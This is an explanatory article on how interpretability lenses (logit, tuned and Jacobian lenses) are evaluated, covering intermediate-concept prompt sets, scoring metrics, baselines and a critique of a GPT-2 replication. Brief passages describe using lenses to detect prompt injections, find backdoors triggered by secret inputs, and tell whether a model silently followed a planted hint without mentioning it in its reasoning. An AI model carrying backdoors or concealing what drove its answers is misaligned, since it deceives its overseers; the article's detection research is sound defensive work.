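# How to build a set of failure cases for interpretability lenses, and how to tell whether one readout beats another

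## What a lens reads, and why there is no answer key

Interpretability lenses are methods that turn a language model's internal activations into words a person can read. They belong to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network's internal mechanisms relate to its behavior. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys the field at length. A lens applied partway through a model's computation produces a ranked list of words, called a readout, for one layer and one position in the text. Readouts are appealing because they may show things the model computes but never writes down, such as the middle step of a calculation.

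Several lenses are now in use, and they often give different lists for the same activation. It is hard to tell which list is right because nobody has an independent record of what the activation represents.

### One prompt, from tokens to answer

Take the prompt "the color of the planet fourth from the Sun is". A language model splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token has a position. Nearly all current language models are transformers, networks that keep one long vector of numbers at every position and send it through a stack of layers. Each layer reads the vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in:

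$$h_{\ell+1} = h_\ell + F_\ell(h_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the vector at layer $\ell$ and $F_\ell$ is the layer's contribution. The notation omits that, through attention, this contribution can also depend on the vectors at earlier positions. The vector $h_\ell$, which every layer reads from and adds to, is called the residual stream. In the earliest layers, it holds little more than the identity of the current token. After the last layer, a normalization step rescales it, and a fixed matrix called the unembedding, $W_U$, turns it into a score for every token in the vocabulary. A softmax then converts the scores into probabilities. At the position of "is", a competent model gives the highest probability to "red".

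"Mars" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the model presumably gets from "planet fourth from the Sun" to Mars, and only then to red. If so, Mars is an intermediate concept and must be somewhere in the residual stream in the middle layers. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda explains in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026) that the residual stream is the bottleneck between layers, so intermediate results have to pass through it.

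### Three lenses with one decoder

The oldest way to look for Mars is to treat a middle layer as if it were the last one and apply the unembedding straight away. This is the logit lens:

$$\text{logit lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell))$$

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, credit the blogger nostalgebraist with introducing the logit lens in 2020, and they show how to derive it. The final vector equals $h_\ell$ plus everything the later layers add, and the logit lens sets the sum of those additions to zero. Hugging Face's *J-Space* explains in plain language that the lens shows which token would come out if every later block contributed no update.

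The architecture doesn't guarantee that the question has a sensible answer. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) points out that the residual stream has no built-in basis. A middle layer may store Mars along whatever direction suits the later computation, and only the last layers have to line up with $W_U$. The unembedding could therefore turn the middle layer's direction for Mars into gibberish.

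The tuned lens adds a learned correction. It passes the activation through an affine map (a matrix $A_\ell$ and an offset $b_\ell$, separate for each layer) before the unembedding:

$$\text{tuned lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell))$$

Belrose and colleagues train the map to match the model's final distribution by minimizing the KL divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. A tuned lens that matched this distribution at every layer of the Mars prompt, with red on top, would have a perfect loss on that prompt whether or not the model was representing Mars at those layers.

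The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, corrects the activation with a matrix that comes from derivatives. Gurnee, Sofroniew, Pearce and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced it at Anthropic. Suppose one nudges the residual stream slightly at layer $\ell$ and position $t$. The nudge travels up through the remaining layers and, by way of attention, across to later positions, so it moves the final-layer vector at every position $t'$ from $t$ onward. For a small enough nudge the relation is linear, and a matrix of partial derivatives, the Jacobian, describes it. The J-lens uses the average of these matrices over prompts, source positions $t$ and later positions $t'$:

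$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\text{prompt},\,t,\,t'\ge t}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \text{J-lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell))$$

The default corpus is one thousand passages of 128 tokens each, and the result is a single square matrix per layer. The lens's top tokens for an activation are the words that the activation makes the model more likely to output, now or later, on average across contexts.

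Gurnee and colleagues average the Jacobians to isolate the model's general disposition to say a word, which a Jacobian from one prompt mixes with that prompt's particular use of the word. But *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) notes that a Jacobian describes the network only near the point where one takes it, and $J_\ell$ averages Jacobians from many points, none of which need be near the Mars prompt. According to *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026), it is still unknown why this average gives sensible words at all.

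The term "J-lens" also covers slightly different versions. The formula averages over later positions, but Petrowitsch and colleagues observe that the reference code sums over them and skips the first 16 positions of each prompt. A constant factor would cancel in the normalization, but a sum gives more weight to source positions early in a passage than an average taken separately for each source position, because early positions have more text after them. Research groups also fit the lens on different amounts of text. Petrowitsch and colleagues used 300 passages from WikiText, and Nanda used 25 prompts. Anyone who reports a J-lens failure should record which version they used.

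The logit lens is a special case of the J-lens. When $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix $I$, $J_\ell h_\ell = h_\ell$ and the second formula becomes the first. *J Lens a failed replication on GPT 2* reports a check of this in code, with a maximum difference of exactly zero. The tuned lens also reduces to the logit lens when $A_\ell = I$ and $b_\ell = 0$, which is where its training starts. All three lenses therefore share a decoder and differ only in what they do to the activation beforehand. They converge in the last few layers, so the interesting disagreements are in the middle of the network.

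Gurnee and colleagues ran the three side by side on a prompt of this kind, with Mars as the intermediate and red as the answer. Layer numbers here are percentages of the model's depth.

| Lens | Map before the unembedding | Source of the map | Top readouts on the Mars prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | none (identity) | assumption that all layers share one basis | fragments such as "vah" and "valea" below layer 58; Mars and red in the upper layers |
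| Tuned lens | $A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell$ | training to match the final prediction | red from layer 38 onward |
| J-lens | $J_\ell h_\ell$ | average derivative over a text corpus | color, then Mars, then red |

### Why nobody can mark the readouts

Halfway through the network, the tuned lens gives "red", the logit lens gives a word fragment, and the J-lens gives "color" or "Mars". Knowing how a person would solve the problem is weaker evidence for the J-lens than it looks, although it is why most readers will feel that the J-lens is right.

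A researcher with access to the model can copy every number in an activation, change any of them and run the rest of the network again, but has no dictionary that translates those numbers into concepts. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* adds that representations in intermediate layers do not naturally fit the vocabulary of human concepts. If so, even a perfect dictionary might have no entry that means simply "Mars".

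*A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) distinguishes ground truth about the process that generates the data from ground truth about the features that actually influence the model's prediction, even if the model relies on spurious correlations. Evaluating a lens requires the second kind. Whoever wrote a prompt about the fourth planet knows that the planet is Mars, but not whether this model used a representation of Mars to reach "red" on this prompt.

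The gap matters in practice. Nanda considers the prompt "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is". The obvious intermediate step is France, but a model might hold a general direction for Frenchness and, in parallel, a direction for "is a capital city", and add the two to get Paris without France being a separate step. He thinks this is unlikely for the Anthropic models because of follow-up experiments in the original paper. But in his replication on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, swapping the answer's direction did strictly better at changing the output than swapping the supposed intermediate's direction. He interprets this as a sign that the questions were too easy and relied on pairs, like France and Paris, that have a simple linear relation. If so, a test on those prompts would have scored lenses against a step that the model may not have taken.

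Experiments can narrow down what an activation means, but two papers give reasons to doubt that they can single out one answer. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) argues that evidence picks out a class of explanations consistent with it, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that even correct causal methods may recover many different explanations of the same behavior. The J-lens is a simple example of the problem. It assigns one direction to each vocabulary token, and since there are more tokens than dimensions in the residual stream, many different combinations of these directions add up to the same activation. Gurnee and colleagues get around this by looking for combinations of only a few directions, typically no more than 25, but such a combination never captures more than 10% of the activation's variance.

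### Misses and false alarms

A lens can miss content that is in the activation, or it can raise a false alarm by reading out content that isn't there. Nanda expects the J-lens to do both, because some concepts have no token of their own and the averaging is crude.

Both definitions depend on an unstated cutoff for how far down the ranking one looks for a concept. Every lens scores the whole vocabulary, so a "blank" readout is in practice a list of junk tokens. The tuned lens appears to miss Mars if one checks only the top rank, but Gurnee and colleagues found Mars at lower ranks in some layers, below predictions of the output.

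A harder problem is that a miss and a correct negative look the same in the readout. The J-lens returns noise in roughly the first third of the network. Those layers may contain nothing the model could put into words, or they may contain such content in a geometry the averaged Jacobian cannot read. Gurnee and colleagues say they do not know which. (The R-lens, a variant with a different backward pass, bears on this question.) Some top tokens in the middle layers also make no sense to human readers. These may be false alarms caused by noise from the averaging, but they may instead reflect a concept without a single-token name or real content that the reader fails to recognize.

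Researchers already draw conclusions from the absence of certain words in a readout. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) measures how often words related to falsity appear in J-lens readouts while a model answers from a prompt that states a false fact, and interprets a low rate as a sign that the model treats the statement as true. This interpretation may well be correct, but it assumes that such words would appear in the readout if the model represented the statement as false.

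A false-negative rate for a lens means little until someone specifies what the lens is supposed to find. Gurnee and colleagues had a model continue passages with a fixed line width. It broke its lines at about the right column, which requires some running count of characters, yet number tokens were essentially absent from the J-lens. When they asked for the length of a line in one such passage, the model answered 46, and number tokens appeared in the J-lens at twenty positions. The model was using the count both times, but the readout showed it only the second time. The first readout is a miss if the lens is supposed to show everything the activation represents. But the J-lens has the narrower aim of finding content that the model is poised to verbalize, and by that standard the first readout could be accurate.

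### What "better" can mean

The same goes for claims that one lens beats another, which tend to run together three different achievements.

One is predicting the output. When Belrose and colleagues call the tuned lens more predictive than the logit lens, they mean that its distribution at a middle layer is closer to the model's final distribution. The final distribution is on record, so it serves as an answer key for this question, which is different from the one about Mars.

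Another is naming what the activation represents at the moment of reading. People usually want this from a lens, but there is no answer key for it. It conflicts with prediction on the Mars prompt, where "red" at layer 38 is an excellent forecast but, if the model is still working out which planet to look up, a poor description.

The last is helping an investigator, such as someone checking whether a model has a hidden behavior. A lens with many false alarms might still do this well if the investigator can check each lead quickly. Nanda values the J-lens on roughly these grounds, as clearly useful for generating hypotheses but less so for validating them. Conversely, a lens might name concepts correctly and add nothing, because the investigator could have learned the same thing by asking the model. *Pando* (2026), a benchmark of interpretability methods, accounts for this by using models whose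 behavior follows a known decision tree. It credits a method only for how much better it predicts that behavior than methods that never look inside the model. Scores on prepared cases can also make a lens look better than it is. Petrowitsch and colleagues study methods for finding backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that a secret trigger switches on. They rank the methods by how high a word naming the behavior appears in the readout, and they warn that a real auditor would not have that word.

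Without an answer key, researchers have checked readouts against the model's own output, intermediate steps that the prompt's writer set in advance, the effect of removing or swapping a direction in the activation, secrets they trained into a model, and other readouts.

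## Scoring a lens by how well it predicts the model's output

The model's own output is the easiest thing to check a readout against. Running the model gives its final distribution at every position of any text, so researchers don't need to write special prompts or decide beforehand what the model should be representing. The score also takes little enough compute to average over millions of tokens. But a lens can score well while reading very little from the activation.

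### How the tuned lens beat the logit lens

In 2023, Belrose and colleagues described a transformer as forming an early prediction of the next token and revising it layer by layer. On this view, a lens should recover the prediction at each layer, and these predictions should approach the final output smoothly. The researchers trained the lens's affine maps to match the model's output distribution rather than the actual next token, because the actual tokens could have taught the maps things about language that the model hadn't learned. Where possible, they trained on validation text held out from the model's pretraining. GPT-2 and BLOOM have no public validation text, so for those models they used the Pile, a large public text collection. Training took 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each.

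They compared the lenses on 16.4 million tokens of separate text. Their main measure was perplexity, which is lower when a predictor assigns higher probability to the token that actually comes next. A perplexity of 20 is equivalent to choosing evenly among 20 tokens. The tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens in every comparison, on models of up to 20 billion parameters.

On some of these models the logit lens failed badly. It gave no interpretable predictions for GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21. In more than half of the layers of BLOOM and OPT 125M, its top token was often the token the model had last read. It worked reasonably well on GPT-2, which matters for a replication discussed below.

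Belrose and colleagues also measured bias. They call a lens unbiased if each token $v$ gets the same probability from the lens as from the model, averaged over a whole dataset:

$$\mathbb{E}_x[q_\ell(v\mid x)] = \mathbb{E}_x[p(v\mid x)]$$

Here $q_\ell$ is the lens's distribution at layer $\ell$, and $p$ is the model's final distribution. For most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens's average distribution was 4 to 5 bits away from the model's. For comparison, the final outputs of two Pythia models, one about 75 times the size of the other, were 0.0068 bits apart. The tuned lens removed most of the logit lens's bias.

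Researchers still train tuned lenses with this objective. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), a paper on when an open model can help explain a closed one, used such lenses to check whether its results depended on using the logit lens. The results didn't appear to, although the check used a single random seed.

Accurate predictions from middle layers can be useful in themselves. Belrose and colleagues used them to try to detect prompt injections, which are messages planted in a prompt to make a model ignore its instructions. They recorded how likely each answer looked through the tuned lens at every layer of Pythia 12B, then ran standard outlier detectors, trained only on normal prompts, on these records. Detection was perfect or nearly perfect on five of nine tasks, and the logit lens did worse on most tasks. But a baseline without a lens also scored perfectly on those five tasks by measuring only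 how unusual one middle-layer activation was. The tuned lens beat this baseline on one of the nine tasks.

They had clearer success estimating how hard an example is. They counted the layers it takes for the lens's top prediction to stop changing, and correlated this with how late in training the model settled on its answer. The correlation was higher for the tuned lens than for the logit lens on 8 of 11 tasks. On one of these, which asks whether two questions mean the same thing, it was 0.585 for the tuned lens and −0.340 for the logit lens. Output agreement is the right thing to train for here, because the aim is to measure when the model's prediction settles.

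### The ranking reverses for intermediate concepts

The appendix to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* applies the same kind of test to the J-lens. At each layer, Gurnee and colleagues measured the KL divergence between each lens's distribution and the model's next-token distribution, how often the two had the same top token, and the entropy of the readout. The tuned lens was the best predictor at every depth, and the J-lens was the worst overall, with a higher KL divergence than even the uncorrected logit lens through most of the network. But the J-lens was the most reliable of the three at surfacing a known intermediate concept, and the tuned lens was the least reliable.

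They regard the poor predictions as "a feature rather than a defect", because they never optimized the J-lens to predict the output. Their default version for Claude Sonnet 4.5 takes its derivatives one layer short of the final one. Including the last layer sometimes made the readouts noisier, and they suspect that this layer is largely devoted to calibrating next-token predictions. If so, leaving it out puts the J-lens at a disadvantage on tests of calibrated prediction. Barez and colleagues make the same distinction in their survey, where they say that the logit and tuned lenses mainly estimate the next token, while the J-lens characterizes how a representation influences outputs.

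I would not take the argument further, because a matrix of random numbers would also predict the next token less accurately than the logit lens.

A lens can lose this comparison and still be good, but evidence that the J-lens is good has to come from other tests. Output agreement is still a useful sanity check in the last few layers, where any of these lenses should converge on the model's prediction.

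### A constant that improves the score

The tuned lens wins most easily in the early layers, and Gurnee and colleagues looked into why. In roughly the first third of the network, the tuned lens and the logit lens assign nearly the same direction to each token, with a cosine similarity of around 0.9. Yet their readouts almost never agree on the top token. The cosine reflects only the matrix $A_\ell$, so the difference had to come from the offset $b_\ell$. When they removed the offset, the KL divergence between the two lenses fell to nearly zero. At these layers, then, $A_\ell$ is close to the identity and the tuned lens is approximately

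$$\text{softmax}(W_U\,\text{norm}(h_\ell + b_\ell))$$

The offset is the same for every prompt, so whatever it adds to the score doesn't depend on what the model is reading.

It may seem odd that a constant can improve a prediction, but the training objective rewards it. Suppose a predictor must give the same distribution $q$ for every input. The choice that minimizes its average KL divergence from the model's output is the model's average output:

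$$\bar p(v) = \mathbb{E}_x[p(v\mid x)]$$

In English text this distribution favors commas, "the" and other common tokens. It predicts the output for any particular prompt poorly, but much better than the fragments the logit lens tends to give in early layers. It also passes the bias test exactly, because its average is $\bar p$ by construction. A lens could therefore score better on both 2023 measures by moving towards a fixed list of common tokens.

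Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the tuned lens's output doesn't depend on the input at these depths. They may be right, but their result also fits another explanation. Belrose and colleagues introduced the offset because later layers might add something to the residual stream that is far from zero on average. The logit lens leaves this out, so it would give the unembedding a vector unlike any it normally receives. Correcting for this with a constant could make it easier to read the part of the activation that varies with the input. One could tell the two explanations apart by giving the tuned lens activations from the wrong prompts. If its score stays the same, its output doesn't depend on the input.

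### A replication on GPT-2

In September 2026, a LessWrong forum post reported a failed replication of the J-lens. The identity-matrix check mentioned earlier comes from the same post. The author says they are neither an AI researcher nor a developer and used AI to help write all the code. But they checked their derivatives against direct perturbations of the network, and the two agreed to within about one part in a million, so a simple coding error in the derivatives is unlikely to explain the results.

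The first test used 60 held-out prompts on GPT-2 small (124 million parameters). For each layer, the author recorded the rank each lens gave the model's top token. The logit lens's median rank stayed between 1 and 43. The J-lens's median rank was in the thousands in the early layers and only reached roughly 5 to 38 in the last two, so the J-lens lost at all 11 layers. On GPT-2 medium (355 million parameters), the post reports a J-lens win at 1 of 23 layers, but the median ranks there were 221 for the J-lens and 220 for the logit lens, which is a tie at best.

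This test measures how well each lens predicts the model's next token, though the post presents it as a direct test of the claim that the J-lens corrects for changes in representation between layers. Gurnee and colleagues had already reported that the J-lens predicts the next token worse than the logit lens through most of the network, so on this measure the post extends their result to GPT-2, a small, old model. To refute their main claim, the post would have had to show that the logit lens finds known intermediate steps more often than the J-lens does, on prompts where GPT-2 computes those steps.

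GPT-2 is also a favorable case for the logit lens, as the author acknowledges. The author cites a remark by Belrose and colleagues that their results "did not generalize to other models tested", but that remark concerns an experiment on making models less toxic by editing their weights. Their separate observation that the logit lens works reasonably well on GPT-2 is better support, although the tuned lens still did better there in their perplexity comparison. If GPT-2's layers already share a basis to a fair degree, the J-lens has less to correct, and noise in the fitted matrix can easily outweigh the gain.

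It is hard to tell how much of the gap comes from a poor fit. The author first fitted the lens on 30 passages, and increasing the number to 150 changed little. Gurnee and colleagues found that 10 passages were enough for the J-lens to beat the other two lenses at recovering intermediates in Sonnet 4.5, so a shortage of text is probably not the main problem.

The starting position within each passage mattered far more. Petrowitsch and colleagues explain that the reference code skips the first 16 positions because they act as attention sinks, which attract attention regardless of their content and have unusual statistics. In the post's tests, the J-lens's average median rank in the early layers was 8,320 with no positions skipped, 1,937 with 16 skipped and 408 with 32 skipped. The J-lens still lost at every layer, but its rank was falling steeply at the last setting tried, so these numbers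 don't show how well a properly fitted J-lens would do on GPT-2. On Sonnet 4.5, by contrast, Gurnee and colleagues saw no meaningful improvement from leaving out the first several tokens.

### Tokens further ahead

The second test in the post is harder to dismiss because it scores later tokens, where the J-lens should have some advantage. The J-lens is supposed to show what an activation disposes the model to say now or later. The author took activations from layer 9 of GPT-2 small, about three quarters of the way up, and scored both lenses on the tokens at positions p+1 to p+5. The J-lens scored 8 to 9 nats worse than the logit lens at every offset. If these are differences in log-probability, as the unit suggests, the logit lens gave the actual tokens roughly 3,000 to 8,000 times as much probability as the J-lens did.

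It would be natural to reply that the J-lens averages over much longer stretches of text than five tokens. However, Petrowitsch and colleagues cite a follow-up analysis which found that the lens's energy is concentrated on short horizons. A few tokens ahead is therefore a fair place to look. (If p is the position of the activation, the token at p+1 is simply the next token, and only the other four offsets test anything new.)

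A better reply is that the scoring is unfair to the J-lens. Log-probability penalizes confident mistakes heavily, and fitting a J-lens doesn't calibrate its probabilities. A lens could order the candidates sensibly and still score several nats worse than another lens because its distribution is too sharp. Also, most tokens in ordinary text are function words and punctuation. An activation that represents Mars might make "planet" far more likely than usual over the next few tokens while "the" remains more likely at each position. A fairer test would measure how much higher a lens ranks the tokens that actually follow than it usually ranks them.

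The post also says that the gap widens with scale, which would count against the J-lens, but in this test the gap was smaller on GPT-2 medium than on GPT-2 small at all five offsets. The gaps on GPT-2 medium were 4.970, 6.753, 7.239, 7.179 and 7.277 nats, growing over the first three offsets and then staying about flat. We can't infer much about larger systems from two models and one reported layer. I take the second test as weak evidence that the J-lens predicts upcoming text poorly in GPT-2. Predicting upcoming text is a little closer to the lens's purpose than what the first test measured, but still some way from it.

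### Why common tokens score well

Both tests have a weakness that the author came across while trying to rescue the J-lens. GPT-2's final normalization standardizes the residual-stream vector, multiplies it by a learned scale $\gamma$ and adds a learned constant $\beta$. With $\hat h$ for the standardized vector, the token scores are

$$W_U(\gamma \odot \hat h + \beta) = W_U(\gamma \odot \hat h) + W_U\beta$$

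The last term doesn't contain the activation. It gives each token a fixed bonus or penalty, and all the lenses include it because they use the same final step.

A commenter on *A global workspace in language models*, the LessWrong post that announced the J-lens, claimed that this bonus has a correlation of about 0.67 with the logarithm of a token's frequency. The replication measured 0.656 on a sample of 300,000 tokens. Common tokens therefore start near the top of every readout, whatever the activation contains. Because they are also often the correct next token, a lens that extracts nothing from the activation will still get a respectable score.

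Subtracting the frequency bonus worsened the logit lens's median rank at the first layer of GPT-2 small from 43 to 910, and the J-lens's from 2,759 to 40,992. The J-lens still did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers, so frequency doesn't explain the gap. It does explain much of why the logit lens scored so well at the first layer, where the model has barely begun computing.

After subtraction, the J-lens's median rank of 40,992 is much worse than chance, since GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary and a random ordering would give a median rank near 25,000. The rest of the J-lens's score may have been pushing common tokens down while the bonus pushed them up. If so, removing the bonus leaves only the downward push, and the corrected ranks are no less distorted than the original ones. The commenter found that removing the bonus shifted J-lens readouts below the median token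 frequency on GPT-2 small but not on GPT-2 large. A model whose final normalization adds no constant doesn't have this bonus.

In the post's most instructive result, the author kept only the largest 1% of the entries in the J-lens's fitted matrix and set the rest to zero, hoping to find a cleaner structure. This version beat the logit lens at 7 of 11 layers. But only nine different tokens ever came first in its readouts across the 60 prompts, and the top five contained only filler such as commas and spaces.

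Most of the surviving entries belonged to two dimensions of the residual stream that are known to take extreme values in GPT-2. Belrose and colleagues warned in 2023 that a few such dimensions can dominate a layer's statistics. Here, the two dimensions probably made the thresholded matrix's output nearly the same for every prompt. The readout that won at 7 layers was close to a fixed list of common tokens, yet it scored higher than a lens that does respond to the input.

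Similar artifacts appear in newer models. Petrowitsch and colleagues used the J-lens on Qwen3.5-4B to decode the change in weights from fine-tuning. Compared with the logit lens, it improved the median rank of the word they were looking for in 10 of 12 settings. It rarely improved the rank when they combined layers, because it raised the same unrelated tokens in many layers. A user of the public J-lens demo also commented on the announcement that some odd early-layer readouts seemed independent of the topic. This is only an impression, but it can be tested by running the lens on unrelated prompts.

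### Scoring a predictor that never sees the activation

The remedy is to put a predictor that never sees the activation through the same test and report how far the lens beats it. For KL divergence, the strongest such predictor is the average distribution $\bar p$ from above, which one should estimate on separate text. The useful quantity at layer $\ell$ is then

$$\text{gain}_\ell = \mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, \bar p)\big] - \mathbb{E}_x\big[D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q_\ell)\big]$$

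where $p$ and $q_\ell$ are the distributions of the model and the lens on input $x$. At zero, the lens has told us no more about the output than a fixed list would. For rank-based scores, the equivalent is a list of tokens in order of how often the model puts them first. In the early layers of GPT-2 small, where the J-lens ranked the correct token in the thousands, such a list might well have beaten it. The post doesn't include one, so the thresholded lens is the nearest thing to a blind baseline in it.

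A fixed-list baseline catches only the crudest failure. In the first layers, a lens can make decent predictions from the current token alone, and a table of which tokens usually follow which would do the same without access to the network. That table is a sensible second baseline for early layers, particularly on models like BLOOM and OPT 125M, where the logit lens mostly repeated its input.

A third option is to feed the lens an activation from a different prompt. This keeps all of the lens's built-in biases, including any learned offset, and removes only the connection to the current text. If the score stays the same, it came from those biases.

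Belrose and colleagues ran a control in this spirit when they used lenses to interpret a model's weights. They decoded weight vectors into lists of tokens and scored each list by how similar its tokens were in meaning, then repeated this with randomly shuffled weights. These are their scores for one set of vectors in Pythia 125M, the output weights of its feed-forward layers, with the difference added:

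| Lens | Real weights | Shuffled weights | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | 0.0796 | 0.0688 | 0.0108 |
| Tuned lens | 0.1630 | 0.1532 | 0.0098 |

On the real weights, the tuned lens's lists look twice as coherent as the logit lens's. But they look almost as coherent when the weights are shuffled, and the gap between real and shuffled weights is slightly smaller for the tuned lens than for the logit lens. Belrose and colleagues describe this gap as consistently larger for the tuned lens, although their figures show that in only five of their eight comparisons. They are still right to warn that the improvement would have looked far bigger than it was without the shuffled weights.

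When the aim is to detect a behavior, the baseline should use only the text. Another commenter on the announcement tested the J-lens this way on Qwen2.5-7B. The model answered multiple-choice questions that it couldn't reliably work out, each with a planted hint towards a wrong option. The task was to tell from the readout at layer 20 whether the model had followed the hint. The commenter excluded every case in which the model's written reasoning mentioned the hint, used two phrasings of the hint to choose the words that would indicate the model had followed it, and tested on 282 examples with three other phrasings. The J-lens did not beat a simple word counter run on the transcript. Without that comparison, any accuracy the lens achieved would have looked like evidence that it was reading something hidden. The result covers one behavior on one small model and was reported in a forum comment,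 and the commenter still considers the lens a good source of hypotheses.

Common-token artifacts matter less when the target is a rare word absent from the output, such as "Mars", because a fixed list of commas and articles will almost never contain it.

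## Prompts whose intermediate step is known in advance

To test whether a lens finds words like "Mars", researchers write prompts and decide in advance what the lens should find. Gurnee and colleagues assembled six sets of such prompts for *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They expect each prompt to make the model compute a particular intermediate concept. They used only single-token concepts, because the J-lens has no direction for anything longer, and chose one token position per prompt at which to apply the lens. Other researchers have since reused the sets or written close imitations.

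### The six sets

According to *jacobian-lens*, the documentation of the paper's public code, the prompts are synthetic and Anthropic wrote them. The multihop set has 50 intermediates. *R-Lens*, the post that introduced the R-lens, uses five sets with similar content, and most of the examples below come from it. The arithmetic example is only an illustration.

| Set | What the model should do | Example | Reference answer |
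|---|---|---|---|
| Multihop | identify something the prompt only describes, then recall a fact about it | "the color of the planet fourth from the Sun is" | Mars |
| Multilingual | use an English word internally for a prompt in another language | "lo opuesto de 'grande' es" (the opposite of "big" is) | small |
| Association | recognize a concept that a passage evokes | "She couldn't buy groceries anymore without strangers whispering, pointing, and holding up their phones." | fame |
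| Order of operations | work out one part of a sum before the rest | (3 + 4) × 2 | seven |
| Poetry | plan a rhyme before writing the line | "A wagging tail came bounding through the fog," | dog |
| Typo | recognize the word the writer meant | "We made a reservation at our favorite resturant" | restaurant |

Some of these reference answers are more reliable than others. A model probably can't give the color of the fourth planet without identifying the planet in some form. But it doesn't need to represent "fame" after reading about strangers with phones, because the next token is a full stop either way. In the poetry example, the model may have planned a different rhyme, such as "log" or "frog", and the test would then penalize a lens for correctly not showing "dog". Letting the model finish the couplet and using its own rhyme as the reference answer could avoid this.

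The position where the lens is applied also matters. At the word "planet", the model can't yet identify the planet as Mars. A usage example in *jacobian-lens* has a prompt about the currency of the country shaped like a boot, and applies the lens at the second-to-last token, where the model has just processed the decisive clue. Applying the lens later is also risky, because the model may look something up at one position and pass on only the result. Nanda describes how a model processing "Michael Jordan" retrieves facts such as basketball and Chicago at the token "Jordan", before the later text determines which of them is needed. A lens applied only at the end of the sentence might miss Chicago even though the model had retrieved it.

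### From ranks to one number

Gurnee and colleagues count an intermediate as recovered at $k$ if it is among the lens's top $k$ tokens at any layer. For intermediate $w_i$, only the best rank over all the layers counts:

$$r_i = \min_\ell\ \text{rank}_\ell(w_i), \qquad \text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[r_i \le k]$$

To avoid depending on one value of $k$, they plot pass@k against $\log k$ and take the area under the curve, scaled so that a lens that always ranks the intermediate first scores 1. If $k$ runs from 1 to some maximum $K$, this is

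$$\text{area score} = \frac{1}{\ln K}\int_1^K \text{pass@}k\ \frac{dk}{k}$$

An intermediate with best rank $r$ then contributes $1 - \ln r / \ln K$, or nothing if $r$ is above $K$. With $K$ = 1,000, rank 1 contributes 1, rank 10 contributes 0.67 and rank 100 contributes 0.33. Moving a word from rank 1,000 to rank 100 therefore raises the score as much as moving it from rank 10 to rank 1, although few people would read far enough down the list to notice the change from 1,000 to 100.

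Very different lenses can also get the same score. A lens that ranks half the intermediates first and leaves the rest outside its top 1,000 scores 0.5, and so does a lens that ranks them all around 32nd. Someone who reads the top ten words of each readout would find half the intermediates with the first lens and none with the second, so pass@10 is worth reporting alongside the area.

### Results by set

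The J-lens had the highest area score on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest on multihop and association prompts, and substantial on the other four sets. The Mars prompt, a natural way to introduce the J-lens, belongs to a set on which the much simpler logit lens scores almost as well. The logit lens showed Mars in the upper layers of that prompt, and the score requires only one good layer.

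The tuned lens came last on every set and recovered almost nothing on the association and poetry sets. Gurnee and colleagues point out that in those two sets the token after the reading position is a full stop or a newline, so a lens biased towards next-token predictions is unlikely to show the concept.

An independent run on a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, differs on where the J-lens helps. *The Jacobian lens*, a page from a small teaching project that runs a model in the browser, reports area scores for the same six sets. The project fitted its J-lens on 100 WikiText passages, which took about 11 hours on a laptop. The last column is the difference between the two scores.

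| Set | J-lens | Logit lens | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typo | 0.781 | 0.432 | 0.349 |
| Order of operations | 0.638 | 0.242 | 0.396 |
| Multihop | 0.530 | 0.262 | 0.268 |
| Multilingual | 0.484 | 0.265 | 0.219 |
| Association | 0.053 | 0.003 | 0.050 |
| Poetry | 0.039 | 0.031 | 0.008 |

The J-lens wins on all six sets again, but here its lead is large on multihop and negligible on poetry. The page suggests that the poetry and association prompts are too hard for a model of this size. If the model never plans a rhyme, neither lens can find one, and the poetry scores don't show which lens is better. The same reasoning applies to association, so the evidence for the J-lens comes mainly from the other four sets.

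### Whether the model takes the step

If the reference answer is missing from the readout, the test counts that as a failure of the lens. But the model itself could equally have failed, or reached its answer another way.

The usual precaution is to keep only the questions that the model answers correctly. *R-Lens* does this for its multihop and multilingual sets, but the filter doesn't suit association or typos, where the model has no question to answer. *Silent Dissent* (Ni and Zou, 2026), which reads intermediates from models under pressure to change their answers, uses a stricter filter. Most of its questions come from TwoHopFact, a collection of 45,595 statements that each combine two facts. It kept a statement only if the model could complete the first fact, the second fact and the combination. Depending on the model, 3.2% to 9.2% of the statements passed. Without a filter, most of a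 lens's apparent misses on a collection like this could be gaps in the model's knowledge.

When two lenses are compared on the same model and the same unfiltered prompts, the prompts the model can't answer lower both scores and shrink the gap between them, but don't obviously favor either lens. They are a bigger problem for comparisons between models, because a larger model knows more, which makes its lens look better. They also inflate any estimate of a lens's miss rate.

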